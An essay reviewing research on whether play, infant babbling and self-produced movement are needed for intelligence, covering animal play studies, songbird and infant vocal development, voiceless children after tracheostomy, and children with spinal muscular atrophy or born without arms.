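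In a doctoral thesis on a wild population, *Play and social relationships in the meerkat (Suricata suricatta)*, Sharpe (2005) found none of these benefits. Meerkats that play-fought more did not become better fighters. Those that became dominant had played no more often, and no more successfully, than the littermates they defeated. Play did not reduce aggression between playmates, and meerkats that played more did not stay in the group longer or contribute more to its work. Young meerkats also did not play more with the animals they would later leave the group with. Yet play used energy the animals needed, since they adjusted how much they played to how much they had eaten.

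Sharpe concluded that play is unlikely to serve these purposes in any mammal, and that its most likely function is to promote the growth of the cerebral cortex. The claim about all mammals goes too far. In yellow-bellied marmots, large ground squirrels of the North American mountains, the biologist Daniel Blumstein and two colleagues reported in 2013 that young animals that dominated their playmates tended to be dominant later. Winning at play may teach a marmot to win, or strong, bold marmots may win at both, and observation alone can't show which is true. Researchers have linked play to better motor skills in other ground squirrels, and *Play partner preferences among groups of unfamiliar juvenile male rats* also cites links with temperament and breeding success.

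Sharpe's study is also limited because all young meerkats play, so Sharpe could only compare those that played a lot with those that played less. If an hour of play a day gives a rat much of the benefit, a meerkat that plays moderately may already get the full benefit, and extra play would make no difference. The field results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that more play makes a better fighter, but much weaker evidence about what would happen to a meerkat that never played.

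Animals leave some fighting moves out of their play, which is another reason to doubt that play is rehearsal. National Geographic reports that young elk lock horns when they play but never butt heads, a more dangerous move that they save for real fights. A researcher quoted in the same article thinks play brings no obvious gain in skill but helps an animal manage fear. St John Wallis and colleagues describe a similar theory, called *training for the unexpected*. Playing animals often put themselves at a disadvantage, by rolling over or moving in odd ways, and so get used to losing control and recovering it. On this theory, play should help an animal cope with surprises rather than fight better.

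### Sticks, crows and keas

Play fighting teaches an animal about other animals. If play also helps with physical problems, play with objects is the most likely kind to do so. In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch reported a test with six young chimpanzees. He put food out of reach and left a rake-like tool beside it. Only two got the food within half an hour, and one of them already used sticks regularly. Birch then left sticks in the chimpanzees' enclosure for three days. The chimpanzees used the sticks to poke, pry and reach for things, and when Birch repeated the test, all six got the food within about 20 seconds.

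At the time, many psychologists thought chimpanzees solved such problems by sudden insight. Birch's result suggests that this insight depends on having handled similar things before. But the study had only six chimpanzees, and all of them received sticks and had already seen the problem once, so there was no comparison group to show how much a second attempt alone would have helped. Even if handling the sticks explains the whole improvement, the chimpanzees learned about sticks. Testing general ability would require a problem that sticks cannot solve.

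In 2017 Megan Lambert and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with New Caledonian crows and keas, which are large and very playful parrots from New Zealand. The birds could explore unfamiliar objects, some of which would work as tools in a later task. Several birds of both species then picked working tools more often than chance would predict, but only if they had explored the objects first. So these birds learned something useful by handling objects when no reward was on offer.

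The birds had a chance to explore again after they had found out what the objects were for. Neither species explored for longer or in a different way. A person who knew that some of the objects were tools would probably test which ones were stiff or heavy enough. The crows and keas seem to have picked up this information as a by-product of curiosity. That is still an advantage, because an animal can't know in advance which facts about an object it will need.

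Handling an object can also be exploration rather than play. An animal explores an object to find out what it does, and once it knows, it may play by trying out what it can do with the object. Neither Birch nor Lambert and colleagues separated exploration from play. St John Wallis and colleagues note that most of the evidence linking play to flexibility concerns social play, and ask for more experiments on play with objects and on running and jumping.

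### Pretend play in children

In the 1970s, an experiment by Kathy Sylva, Jerome Bruner and Paul Genova seemed to repeat Birch's result with young children, who had to join sticks together to reach a prize. Those who had first played freely with the materials did about as well as those who had watched an adult demonstrate the solution, and much better than those who had done neither.

This result appears to show that play helps, but not that doing teaches what watching cannot, since the watchers did as well as the players. Even the apparent benefit of play may have come from the testers. In the 1980s Peter Smith and Tony Simon suspected that testers who knew which children had played were helping those children without meaning to. When they repeated the experiment with testers who did not know, the advantage of play disappeared.

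Children also pretend, which few if any other animals do. A child who talks into a banana as though it were a telephone is treating one thing as another, and many psychologists and teachers have thought this exercises abstract thought. In 2013 Angeline Lillard and colleagues reviewed several decades of research on pretend play in *The Impact of Pretend Play on Children's Development*. They concluded that the evidence did not support strong claims that pretending causes development, and they found no firm case that it makes children more intelligent. Many of the studies had the fault that Smith and Simon noticed. In others, children in the pretend-play group also got more attention from adults, which could explain the gains equally well.

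St John Wallis and colleagues are more positive, but about flexibility rather than intelligence. They cite three trials in which play improved children's ability to switch between tasks or rules. The children did eight weeks of pretend play in one trial, seven weeks of role play in another, and a single nine-minute session of physical play in the third. The last result should make us cautious about the other two. Nine minutes is too short to change how a child's mind develops, but probably long enough to make a child more alert. A test given soon after a long programme could pick up the same temporary effect.

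Their other evidence is correlational. Six- and seven-year-olds whose teachers rated them as good at leading play, or at following other children's rules, were also better at switching between rules for sorting cards. But children may play well with others because they switch rules easily. In another study, children whose parents thought play was important were more flexible in a Hungarian sample but not in an Ethiopian one, which would be surprising if play itself produced the flexibility.

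These results don't rule out a benefit that the tests miss. The psychologists Junyi Chu and Laura Schulz argued in 2020 that children's play is striking because children so often make up pointless goals and needless difficulties, such as reaching the door without stepping on the floor. An invented problem forces a child to search for a plan they wouldn't otherwise need. Chu and Schulz think this could help people come up with new ideas. If they are right, the benefit should appear over years and in the variety of problems a child can think of, and a test of switching between card games after eight weeks would not detect it.

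### When early practice pays

If play is practice, it is odd that animals play so early instead of waiting until they need the skill, since play uses energy and exposes them to predators. A little algebra shows when practising early would be worthwhile.

Suppose an animal can learn a skill in two ways. It can learn on the job, in which case each clumsy attempt costs it *L*, such as a lost meal or an injury. Or it can play beforehand. Each bout of play costs *c* and teaches only a fraction *f* of what a real attempt would, so the animal needs 1/*f* bouts to replace one clumsy attempt, at a total cost of *c*/*f*. It also benefits only if it lives long enough to use the skill, which has a probability *p*. Play is worth its cost when *c*/*f* is less than *p* × *L*, or in other words when

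*c* < *p* × *f* × *L*.

For example, if half the young survive and a bout of play teaches a fifth as much as a real attempt, the bout is worthwhile only if it harms the animal less than a tenth as much as a clumsy real attempt would.

The formula helps explain several facts about play. Parents who feed and guard their young make *c* small, so animals with long childhoods should play more. Play should suit skills such as escaping a predator, where a first failure is disastrous and *L* is therefore very large. An animal that loses little by missing a grasshopper can learn to catch grasshoppers by hunting them. Play that leaves out the dangerous moves, as elk play does, has a small *f* for those moves.

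The formula also shows why the meerkats are such a problem for the practice theory. A meerkat that loses a fight for dominance can lose most of its chance to breed, so *L* is enormous and even slightly useful practice should be worthwhile. Yet Sharpe found no improvement in fighting, which suggests that *f* is close to zero for play fighting. We need experiments to find out whether a particular kind of play is practice for anything, because the formula only predicts when practice would be worthwhile.

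A program that learns a game inside a computer can fail millions of times and lose only computing time, so it has little need for a safe, early period of play before the real attempts. A robot that can break itself or hurt somebody is more like a young animal, and its builders have a reason to let it practise where mistakes do little harm.

### How far the effects reach

Play most clearly improves the skills an animal uses while playing. Rats that wrestle get better at handling other rats, and chimpanzees that play with sticks get better at using them. The closest thing to a broader change in thinking is the effect on reversal learning, but rats that had not played could still do the task, using a simpler strategy. These results are consistent with play facilitating most skills and perhaps enabling a few social ones. None of these experiments found that a lack of play left an animal without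 the general ability to learn to solve unfamiliar problems.

Experiments therefore give little support to the comparisons of brain size and play across species. If play made animals generally cleverer, depriving rats of it should have affected their performance on tests such as memory for objects, but it didn't. The abilities most clearly linked to play, such as judging how hard to bite a companion, are also ones that a machine without a body may not need in the same form. Human infants, however, play with sounds long before they can wrestle or pretend, and this gives them practice at something language models do need.

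## Infant babbling: what it does and whether speech needs it

Babies make about 3,500 speech-like sounds a day, or nearly five a minute if they are awake for twelve hours, according to *Cross-species parallels in babbling* (ter Haar, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021), a review of vocal development in people and other animals. These squeals, growls, vowel-like noises and, later, syllables make up more than four fifths of all infant utterances, so babies babble far more than they cry. They babble even more often when they are addressing nobody than when they are face to face with someone, and usually with a neutral expression. Babbling looks a lot like play with objects, since a baby often repeats one sound over and over. If children need all this practice to talk, at least one part of human intelligence depends on bodily action.

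### From squeals to syllables

The stages overlap, and the ages vary from child to child. Most of the ages below come from *Features of animal babbling* (Langehennig-Peristenidou, Romero-Mujalli and colleagues, 2023), a study of mouse lemurs that compares them with human infants.

| Approximate age | Sounds |
|---|---|
| Birth to 2 months | Vowel-like sounds, made without shaping the mouth as an adult would |
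| 2 to 4 months | "Gooing", the first sounds that use the tongue and lips |
| 3 to 8 months | Much playing with the voice, and loose syllables with a slow change from consonant to vowel |
| From 6 to 10 months | Well-formed syllables, often in strings such as "baba" or "nana" |
| Around 12 months | First words |

Researchers call the well-formed syllables *canonical*. They differ from earlier syllables mainly in timing, because the infant now moves from consonant to vowel about as fast as an adult. Babbling continues after the first words, until at least 16 months.

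Infants go through these stages in many cultures and languages. Premature babies and babies with Down syndrome or autism go through them too, although their syllables sometimes come late. Babies in poorer families tend to make fewer sounds. Researchers know little about babies in foraging communities.

An infant's first words tend to contain the same consonants and vowels that the infant babbled, according to *Learning to Produce Syllabic Speech Sounds via Reward-Modulated Neural Plasticity*, which describes a computer model that babbles. This overlap doesn't prove that babbling was practice for the words, because some sounds are easier for a small mouth to make and would appear in both even if babbling had taught the child nothing.

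### Learning what one's own mouth does

The usual explanation of how babbling could help runs in steps:

1. The infant moves its lips, tongue and vocal cords in varied ways and hears what comes out.
2. Over thousands of attempts, it learns which movements produce which sounds.
3. When it hears an adult say "ba", it can try the movements that produced the most similar sound.
4. It hears how far off the attempt was and adjusts.

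The third step is difficult because an infant's throat and mouth are much smaller than an adult's, so even a perfect infant "ba" doesn't sound like the mother's. Parents may solve this problem without knowing it, by imitating their babies. If the infant says something like "ba" and the mother answers "ba", the infant can connect its own movement directly with the adult version of the sound.

Here again, the infant has the actor's advantage over a bystander. It must learn from its own motor commands, because another person's would not fit its mouth. By babbling, it learns how to work its mouth, but not what "ball" means or how to put a sentence together.

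### Answers that come in time

In natural interactions, caregivers respond to about 30 to 50 per cent of infants' sounds, as Diprossimo, Meyer and colleagues (2026) note in *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption*. Caregivers also use shorter utterances and fewer different words when answering a babble, so a baby who babbles gets simpler speech to learn from.

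*Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words* (Terrace, Bigelow and Beebe, 2022) describes an experiment in which Goldstein and Schwade tested whether the timing of mothers' responses to babbling matters. Mothers of nine-month-olds responded to their babies' babbling with either a clear vowel or a word that alternated consonants and vowels. In a comparison condition, babies got the same kinds of response, but out of step with their babbling. When mothers responded in step with the babbling, babies who heard vowels made more clear vowels, and babies who heard words made more consonant-vowel syllables. Babies in the comparison condition did not adopt their mothers' patterns.

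Both groups heard speech and both babbled, so the difference must come from the link between the two. The kitten experiments needed this kind of control and only partly had it. The babies could probably already make all the sounds involved, so the mothers' answers changed how often the babies used each sound and did not teach them new ones. The experiment was also short, so it can't show whether a child who never got well-timed answers would talk later or worse. A longer trial that Diprossimo and colleagues cite is more informative. Researchers coached parents, starting when their babies were six months old, to respond more to what the babies did, and at 18 months these children had better vocabularies. This is good evidence that such answers help, but it doesn't show that children need them.

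Babies also seem to learn the sounds of a language better from people than from recordings. Young infants can hear differences between speech sounds that their own language doesn't use, but they gradually lose this ability between 6 and 12 months. In another experiment that Terrace and colleagues describe, English-learning nine-month-olds kept the ability to distinguish Mandarin sounds after 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers. Babies who saw or heard only recordings of the same speakers did not keep it. They may have paid less attention to the recordings, as Walk suspected of the carried kittens. Neural networks do learn to distinguish speech sounds by training on recordings, so the need for a live speaker probably reflects how babies learn rather than a general limit on learning from recordings.

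Diprossimo and colleagues tested whether the response to a baby's sounds has to come from a person. They put 30 babies aged five to six months in front of a plush monkey that moved its head and repeated whatever it heard. An adult showed each baby how the toy worked and then hid, leaving the baby alone with it for three minutes. The experimenter then switched the toy off without the baby noticing and kept recording for up to two and a half minutes.

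While the toy was on, the babies made about 5 per cent more sounds in each 15-second stretch than in the one before, a rise of roughly 60 per cent over the three minutes. Diprossimo and colleagues conclude that the babies quickly learned that their voices made the toy respond.

The evidence for this is thin. No group of babies saw a toy that moved and made noises at random, so babies might get more vocal in front of any funny toy once they are used to it. The rise in vocalising was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the first 15 seconds, when the babies were unusually quiet. Babies whose toy responded to a larger share of their sounds did not vocalise significantly more. Another 24 babies dropped out because they became upset, which may have left a calmer and chattier group.

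The researchers also expected the babies to vocalise more for a while when the toy went silent, as if to test whether it still worked, and then to give up. Average vocalising rose and fell a little, but the pattern was not statistically significant. Babies of this age do vocalise more when their mother suddenly stops responding and keeps a blank face, but they have had months to learn what to expect from her.

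### Kicking, flailing and reaching

Babies explore their limbs in much the same way as their voices. In 1969 Carolyn Rovee and David Rovee ran a ribbon from a baby's ankle to the mobile hanging above the crib, so that kicking moved the mobile. Babies of about ten weeks soon kicked much more. Many researchers have since used versions of this experiment to find out when babies begin to feel that they control something.

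Diprossimo and colleagues summarise a dispute about what the extra kicking means. A simulated agent with no idea of cause and effect could show the same increase by repeating whatever it did just before something pleasant happened. The baby's behaviour after somebody unties the ribbon should be more revealing, since a baby who kicks harder for a while appears to be checking whether the kicks still work. The plan for the toy monkey followed this reasoning, so the missing burst of noise mattered a great deal to the researchers.

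Some newborn arm movements that look random may not be. In 1995 Audrey van der Meer and two colleagues pulled gently on newborns' wrists, toward their feet. The babies resisted and kept an arm up when they could see it, either directly or on a video screen, and let it drop when they couldn't. So babies a few weeks old seem to make some of these movements to watch what their own arms do, as one would expect if motor babbling taught them about their bodies.

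Most babies begin to reach for things successfully at four or five months. In 2002 Amy Needham and two colleagues gave three-month-olds mittens with Velcro on the palms and toys with Velcro edges, so that a clumsy swipe was enough to pick up a toy. After about two weeks of short play sessions at home, these babies looked at toys and swatted at them more than untrained babies did, even without the mittens. Klaus Libertus and Needham later compared these "sticky mittens" with a version in which parents moved the toys and touched them to the babies' palms. Only the babies who picked up the toys themselves became keener to grasp things.

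If this is right, it is a human counterpart to the experiment with the active and carried kittens, with less deprivation. But Joshua Williams, Daniela Corbetta and Yu Guan found in 2015 that babies who practised with ordinary, non-sticky mittens learned to reach at least as well. The benefit may come from having an attractive toy within reach every day, with the feeling of success adding little. In 2021 van den Berg and Gredebäck critically appraised the whole method and questioned how much the experiments support. Even the original results concern babies doing something a few weeks earlier than they otherwise would, so they support the facilitating claim at most.

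### Birds and bats that babble

Experimenters can't silence or deafen babies, but they have done both to birds. A young songbird begins with *subsong*, a stream of highly variable sounds. It then moves on to plastic song, which has recognisable separate notes in a varying order, and finally to the fixed song of an adult. Young birds produce a lot of subsong when no other bird is involved, even if they grew up in complete isolation.

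Pups of the greater sac-winged bat, a species from Central and South America, start to babble at about two weeks old. They mix syllables from the adult repertoire with the calls they use to summon their mothers, and they stop abruptly when they are weaned at ten weeks. Over that time, some of their syllables come to resemble those in the territorial song of the adult males around them, whether or not the males are related to them. Female pups do this too, although the song is a male one. Rehearsal for singing therefore can't be the whole explanation, and ter Haar and colleagues suggest that babbling may also encourage the mother to look after the pup.

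The biologist Tecumseh Fitch proposed that babbling may be a prerequisite for complex vocal learning, which means changing one's sounds after hearing others. Ter Haar and colleagues found no report of a species that learns its sounds without at least rudimentary babbling. But they point out that there are around 4,000 species of songbird alone, and researchers have studied the development of very few.

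Variable early sounds also occur in animals that have little to learn. The eastern phoebe, a North American bird, develops its normal song even if researchers deafen it when young, yet it still spends a long time producing variable versions first. Baby marmosets babble from their first weeks, although hearing others seems not to change the calls they end up with. Langehennig-Peristenidou and colleagues found that infant mouse lemurs produce variable streams of syllables whether or not their siblings are there, and that by weaning the streams resemble an adult call. Perhaps any animal with a complicated set of calls has to exercise its voice when young, and animals that learn from others also use that period to learn.

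*Babbling opens the sensory phase for imitative vocal learning* (Leitão and Gahr, 2024) reports the most direct test of what babbling does for learning. A young male zebra finch memorises a song, usually its father's, and then practises until its own song matches. Biologists had generally thought that memorising begins first and that babbling is the start of practice. Leitão and Gahr suspected that a young male can memorise the song only once it has begun to babble.

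Leitão and Gahr gave some male birds a testosterone implant when they were 16 days old. These birds began to babble at about 20 days, a week earlier than normal. The researchers took the father away on day 25, when the treated birds had been babbling for several days and most untreated birds had not begun. Once the young birds were adults, the researchers compared their songs with the father's. A similarity above 50 per cent counts as learning.

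| Young males | Babbled while the father was there | Similarity to the father's song |
|---|---|---|
| Testosterone, father until day 25 | Yes | 61% |
| No testosterone, father until day 25 | Mostly not | 33% |
| No testosterone, father until day 35 | Yes | 64% |
| Testosterone, no father | Yes, but no father | 31% |

The birds that babbled early learned as well as normal birds, and the birds that had not yet babbled learned about as little as birds that had never heard a father sing. Testosterone had started the early babbling, but it could also have sharpened the birds' hearing. Leitão and Gahr therefore gave the hormone to another 16 birds and punctured an air sac in seven of them, so that these seven made the movements of singing but hardly any sound. The sac healed after about two days, and they then removed the father. The adult songs of the seven birds were 37 per cent similar to the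 father's, compared with 57 per cent for the nine birds that could still hear themselves babble. Neither the hormone nor the commands to the voice organ were enough, so the birds apparently had to hear the sounds they made.

Leitão and Gahr mention a fact that limits their striking result. Female zebra finches memorise their father's song even though they do not sing. Zebra finches can therefore store a song without practising one, and babbling may open up only the memory that males use for singing. Ter Haar and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a weight on the neck kept young zebra finches from singing. These birds could still learn the song later, even in adulthood, but they first practised with subsong or plastic song.

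### Hearing one's own voice

Songbirds deafened early still begin subsong, but it never settles into fixed syllables. Deaf babies similarly make as many sounds in their first year as hearing babies do, and all the same types in the first six months, so the urge to babble must be innate. But deaf babies begin producing well-formed syllables very late.

Langehennig-Peristenidou and colleagues state that deaf infants never produce such syllables, while ter Haar and colleagues write that deafness delays them but does not prevent them. The second account is probably more accurate, because Kimbrough Oller, who co-wrote that review, carried out much of the original research, but researchers have followed few deaf babies over time. Gaining hearing can remove the delay. One girl born deaf received a cochlear implant, which sends sound signals directly to the hearing nerve, at five months and started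 to babble at eight months, the normal age.

These findings show that hearing matters for syllables, but a deaf baby misses both its own voice and other people's. If babies need only to hear other people speak, they could learn the sounds of their language by listening, and babbling would be a side effect. Testing this requires children who can hear others but can't make a sound.

Deaf children whose parents use sign language learn it without needing a voice. In 1991 Laura-Ann Petitto and Paula Marentette reported that deaf babies with signing parents babble with their hands, repeating meaningless parts of signs. So language does not require vocal practice, though these babies were still practising with their bodies.

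### Children who could not make a sound

Some babies have a windpipe so narrow that they can't breathe through it. Surgeons make an opening in the neck below the voice box and insert a tube, an operation called a *tracheostomy*. Air then bypasses the vocal cords, and many of these children can't cry or babble until surgeons have repaired the windpipe and removed the tube. Because they can hear normally, they can help show whether speech needs babbling.

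Ter Haar and colleagues conclude from such cases that learning to talk does not require extensive babbling, because the children often begin to talk within a few months of the repair, and some produce words after two or three. They add that a short period of babble-like practice seems to come first. The reports they cite are less encouraging, and their authors drew different conclusions.

In *Linguistic significance of babbling*, Locke and Pearson (1990) describe a girl called Jenny, who had a breathing tube and was generally voiceless from 5 to 20 months of age, though her thinking and social behaviour were normal. After surgeons removed the tube, she made about a tenth of the well-formed syllables expected of a normally developing infant. She used very few consonants, most of them made with the lips. Deaf babies show the same pattern, but Jenny had heard other people talk all her life,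 which is evidence that babies need to hear their own voices. At 22 months, she used only a handful of words, when most children use dozens at least. Locke and Pearson concluded that babbling normally makes it easier to develop speech and language.

In *Changes in speech and language development of a young child after decannulation*, Kraemer, Plante and Green (2005) describe a boy who was voiceless for much longer, from birth until he was 2 years and 11 months old. They tracked his speech for 24 weeks after the repair. The review's conclusion is also based partly on their report.

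*Babbling, vegetative function, and language development after cricotracheal resection in aphonic children* (Bohm, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes the largest group of voiceless children with a documented babbling stage. All seven received a tube before they were two months old, counting from their due date, and had no voice until surgery repaired their airways. Their first sounds afterwards were reflexes such as coughs, which they gradually learned to make on purpose. All seven then went through a stage of babbling well-formed syllables before they began to speak. Bohm and colleagues concluded that babbling is necessary for speech.

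The conclusion that babbling is necessary is too strong. Simple syllables are the easiest place for a child with a new voice to start, so they would come before words whether or not they were necessary. A counterexample would also be hard to recognize, because a three-year-old's clumsy first attempts at words would sound like babbling. The speed of the children's progress is more telling than the order. *Babbling Is Necessary for Speech and Language Development* (Pondrom, 2010), a summary for ear, nose and throat doctors, describes their progress through syllables to speech as accelerated. If so, an older child needs much less practice than the months of babbling a baby normally gets.

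Studies of more children suggest that the age at which a child gains a voice makes a large difference. Sell and MacCurtain, in *Speech and language development in children with acquired subglottic stenosis*, summarise a 1981 study by Simon and Handler of 23 children who had been voiceless for four months to four years. Children who had the tube removed before the usual age for starting to talk had speech and language in line with their general intelligence. Those who had it removed later were behind in both, and the longer they had had it, the further behind they were.

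Jiang and Morrison (2003) found similar results in *The influence of long-term tracheostomy on speech and language development in children*. Of the children without a neurological disorder, 60.9 per cent had normal speech and language, which would be 14 of 23. These children typically had the tube removed at 14.5 months, after most of the babbling stage, while those with delayed speech typically had it removed at 23 months. If the children with normal speech were silent while they had the tube, their results are strong evidence against the idea that a child must babble through the first year. However, some children can make sounds around a tube, so a few of them may have had some practice.

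The other children's delays are also hard to blame on lost babbling, because children who keep the tube longer are usually sicker and have spent longer in hospital. Many were born very early, and Sell and MacCurtain cite estimates that 15 to 35 per cent of babies with a very low birth weight are late talkers even without severe hearing loss or intellectual disability, compared with 2 to 3 per cent of healthy babies born at term. A silent baby also gets fewer of the responses that Goldstein and Schwade studied, because parents find it harder to know what to say to a child who never replies.

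For the question of intelligence, the most useful detail in these reports is how much the children understood. Jenny could barely say anything, but her comprehension of language was close to normal. Sell and MacCurtain mention a study of ten children with tubes whose understanding was also behind, but less so than their speech. So a child can apparently learn what most words mean, and how they fit together, without the thousands of practice sounds that other babies make. The silent children mainly lacked the link between their vocal movements and sounds, which a program that writes text doesn't need because it has no vocal tract to control.

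Jenny could still crawl, point, drop things and watch what happened, so her case can't show that a child could learn language without acting on the world at all. Children who have been unable to move since birth because of muscle disease provide a closer test.

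## People who grow up with little movement or without sight

Researchers cannot ethically stop a child from moving for years, but some diseases do this while leaving sight, hearing and touch intact. Other conditions cause blindness without limiting movement. These cases bear more directly on intelligence than experiments on kittens and rats do, because people can take tests of reasoning and language.

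Studies of people who grow up with little movement or without sight are more informative when the participants do well than when they do badly. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* illustrates this with people born without arms. If they do a task as well as everybody else, experience of moving one's own arms isn't necessary for it. If they do worse, the missing movement may be the reason, but there are usually other possible causes. A disease that weakens the muscles may also harm the brain, and a sick child may miss school.

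### Reasoning without being able to sit up

Spinal muscular atrophy is an inherited disease that destroys the spinal cord nerve cells controlling the muscles but leaves sensation normal. In type 1, symptoms begin before six months of age, and an untreated child never sits up unaided. Without help with breathing and feeding, these children usually die within a year.

*Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children* (Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues, 2021) describes 22 children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1, aged 3 to 11, at a clinic in Milan. None had received the drugs that now slow the disease. All used machines to help them breathe, and ten had never been able to hold up their heads. The children's speech ranged from none to clearly abnormal.

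Most intelligence tests require a child to talk, draw or handle blocks. Zappa and colleagues used Raven's matrices, in which the child chooses the missing piece of a pattern from six options. The examiner pointed to each option in turn, and the child signalled yes or no with their eyebrows, eyes or a sound. The full test has 36 puzzles and took at least 45 minutes.

The children's median IQ was 120, and none scored below 100, the average for the population. The ten who had never held up their heads did as well as the other twelve. The two oldest, aged 10 and 11, could not speak and scored 4 or less out of 64 on a movement scale, yet both had an IQ of 110. Across the group, movement was strongly correlated with speech (0.83) but not with IQ (0.02).

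Thirteen children also completed a grammar test. They heard a sentence, such as a negative or passive one, and chose the matching picture out of four. Their median score was at the 50th percentile, which is average. Five others didn't finish because they got tired or lost concentration, so this result comes from the children with more stamina.

There are several reasons to distrust the figure of 120. Raven's matrices test only one kind of visual reasoning, and the scores were converted to IQ in steps of ten. The study had no control group and relied on published norms for Italian children. Of the 74 patients with type 1 who came to the clinic, Zappa and colleagues included only stable patients who could signal yes and no, then excluded ten with incomplete records. The examiner had to interpret small movements while pointing at the answers, and Zappa and colleagues describe no precaution against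 unintended hints, the flaw that Smith and Simon found in research on children's play.

Even if these problems had raised every score by 20 points, the true median would still be average. If children had to move their own limbs to become intelligent, we would expect this group to score far below average.

An older study, described in *Cognitive performance of children with spinal muscular atrophy* (Polido, Miranda and colleagues, 2019), did have a control group. Von Gontard and colleagues compared 96 children and adolescents who had the disease with 45 healthy siblings and 59 other healthy children. Those with the disease had normal intelligence, and the adolescents among them scored higher than the controls. However, only 18 had type 1, and some of these were close to the milder type 2.

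### When children with the disease score low

Other children with type 1 have done much worse. *Cognitive impairment in children with 5q-associated spinal muscular atrophy type 1* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a six-year-old girl and an eight-year-old boy in China whose IQs were 40 or below. The girl could follow only simple instructions, and the boy did not recognise familiar objects. Yang and colleagues suggest that early paralysis reduced the children's contact with other people, and that a lack of formal schooling made this worse.

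The children's scores may be too low because standard tests like these rely on speech and hand movements, but their difficulties in daily life suggest a real impairment. Paralysis alone can't explain the impairment, because the ten Milan children who never held up their heads had IQs between 110 and 130. The brain scans suggest another cause, since the girl had slightly enlarged fluid-filled spaces in her brain and the boy had abnormal patches in the white matter, the brain's wiring.

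New drugs now keep many children with type 1 alive, and researchers have found learning difficulties in a good number of them. In one group of 20 treated children, 11 scored below 85 and 9 of these scored 70 or less, according to Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy*, a review of 23 studies. Gnazzo and colleagues discuss three possible causes:

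- The disease may harm the brain directly. The protein that these patients lack is also important outside the spinal cord, and a shortage of it disturbs brain development in mice.
- The tests may require movements that the children can't make.
- The children may learn less because they explore less, depend more on their carers and spend less time with other children.

Only the third explanation would support the claim that intelligence needs a body, and it seems the least likely to be the main cause, since the treated children move far more than untreated ones. Biagi, Rinaldi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gross Motor Function*, studied 32 treated children aged 18 to 30 months. Their median score on the 64-point movement scale was 51.5, compared with 13 for the ten most severely affected children in Milan and 32 for the others there. Yet the treated children's median cognitive score was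 85, compared with 120 in Milan. We can't conclude much from the size of the gap, because the children took different tests at different ages, but if movement were the main cause, we would expect the treated children to score higher. The drugs probably keep alive children whose disease is more severe, in the brain as well as the muscles, while the children who lived for years without them were a select group.

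Biagi and colleagues did find one link that fits the embodiment claim. Skill with the hands predicted cognitive scores, with a correlation of 0.65, even after they allowed for overall movement, which was not a significant predictor. They suggest that toddlers form their first ideas of the world by reaching for things and handling them.

The test itself may also produce the link, because a child who can't lift a cup can't show that they know what is under it. Biagi and colleagues reply that the cognitive items give credit for reaching the goal, however slowly or clumsily. This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. They also accept that severe disease might impair thinking as well as hand use, and a curious toddler may use their hands more.

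Tests that don't require the use of hands would help, but few good ones exist. According to *Insights from Eye-Tracking Technology in Infants* (2026), only three of nine common cognitive tests suit infants with motor impairments. In an experiment that Polido and colleagues summarise, 12 children with spinal muscular atrophy type 1 answered by looking at their choice for two seconds. They matched identical pictures as accurately as healthy children but did worse at matching capital letters with small ones, or numerals with number words. Those tasks depend on schooling, and the children may not have been used to the eye tracker, so the result doesn't show that they reasoned poorly.

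### Children who never crawled

Children with type 2 of the disease can usually sit and reach for things, but they never crawl or walk. Studying them is a good way to test whether children have to move around under their own power to understand space, a question the experiment with carried kittens left open.

In healthy infants, crawling is associated with spatial skill. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) cites a study in which nine-month-olds saw an object and then its mirror image. Only those who could crawl looked longer at the mirror image, as though they noticed that it was a different object. In another study, Dutch children who had walked earlier used more words for place and direction at 32 months. How much children explored, for example by moving about and playing with blocks, predicted their spatial memory at four and six,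 but the age at which they began to move around did not.

Rivière and colleagues then tested children with type 2, aged about 20 months to three years, who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair.

| Task | Children with type 2 | Compared with healthy children of the same age |
|---|---|---|
| Find a toy under a cup after the tray has turned by 180 degrees | 12 | Equal |
| Find a toy after the experimenter has moved it out of sight among three places | 14 | Better |
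| Understand words such as "under" and "behind" | 12 | Equal |
| Use such words | 12 | Better, mainly for "in front of" and "behind" |

These children had learned about space without ever moving through it on their own. One explanation is that they rely on talking. A child who can't fetch a toy has to tell somebody where it is, so a phrase like "behind the chair" is more useful to them than to a child who can get it. Another is that they watch more carefully, as clinicians have noticed. In the second task, they started reaching later than healthy children on the first trial but not on the second trial, which suggests that they were thinking and not just slow. Polido and colleagues also point out that weak muscles may have stopped the children from grabbing impulsively at the wrong place.

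The groups were small, and the children were already about two and a half. Healthy babies stop making the simpler search errors at around twelve months, so children with type 2 might have learned to avoid them later and caught up. The results therefore don't rule out the facilitating claim. They do rule out the enabling claim for these skills, because the children developed them without self-produced travel, even though moving around should matter most for spatial skill.

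### Recognising actions one has never performed

When people watch someone else move, parts of their own motor system become active, as if they were silently imitating the movement. Some researchers concluded that we understand other people's actions through this inner imitation. If so, a person born without arms should find it hard to recognise what other people do with theirs.

*Typical action perception and interpretation without motor simulation* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2016) describes eight experiments with people born with missing or severely shortened arms. Despite some variation between individuals, these people recognised, predicted and remembered arm actions as well as other people did. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reports that some people born with paralysed faces also recognise facial expressions normally.

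The researchers later partly changed their minds. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) compared eight people born without typical arms, five of whom they had already tested, with 27 people who had typical limbs. In one task, participants watched an actress mime actions such as playing the guitar, in clips that started at a third of a second and got longer. The people born without typical arms did not need longer clips than the others to recognize the actions.

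In another task, the actor appeared only as 12 moving dots that marked the joints. The seven participants who had legs recognised a median of 10 out of 20 arm actions, compared with 14 for the control group. They did about as well as the control group on leg actions (18 compared with 17). The eighth, who had been born without legs as well, did worse on both kinds. When the same arm actions appeared as ordinary films, all eight recognised nearly all of them.

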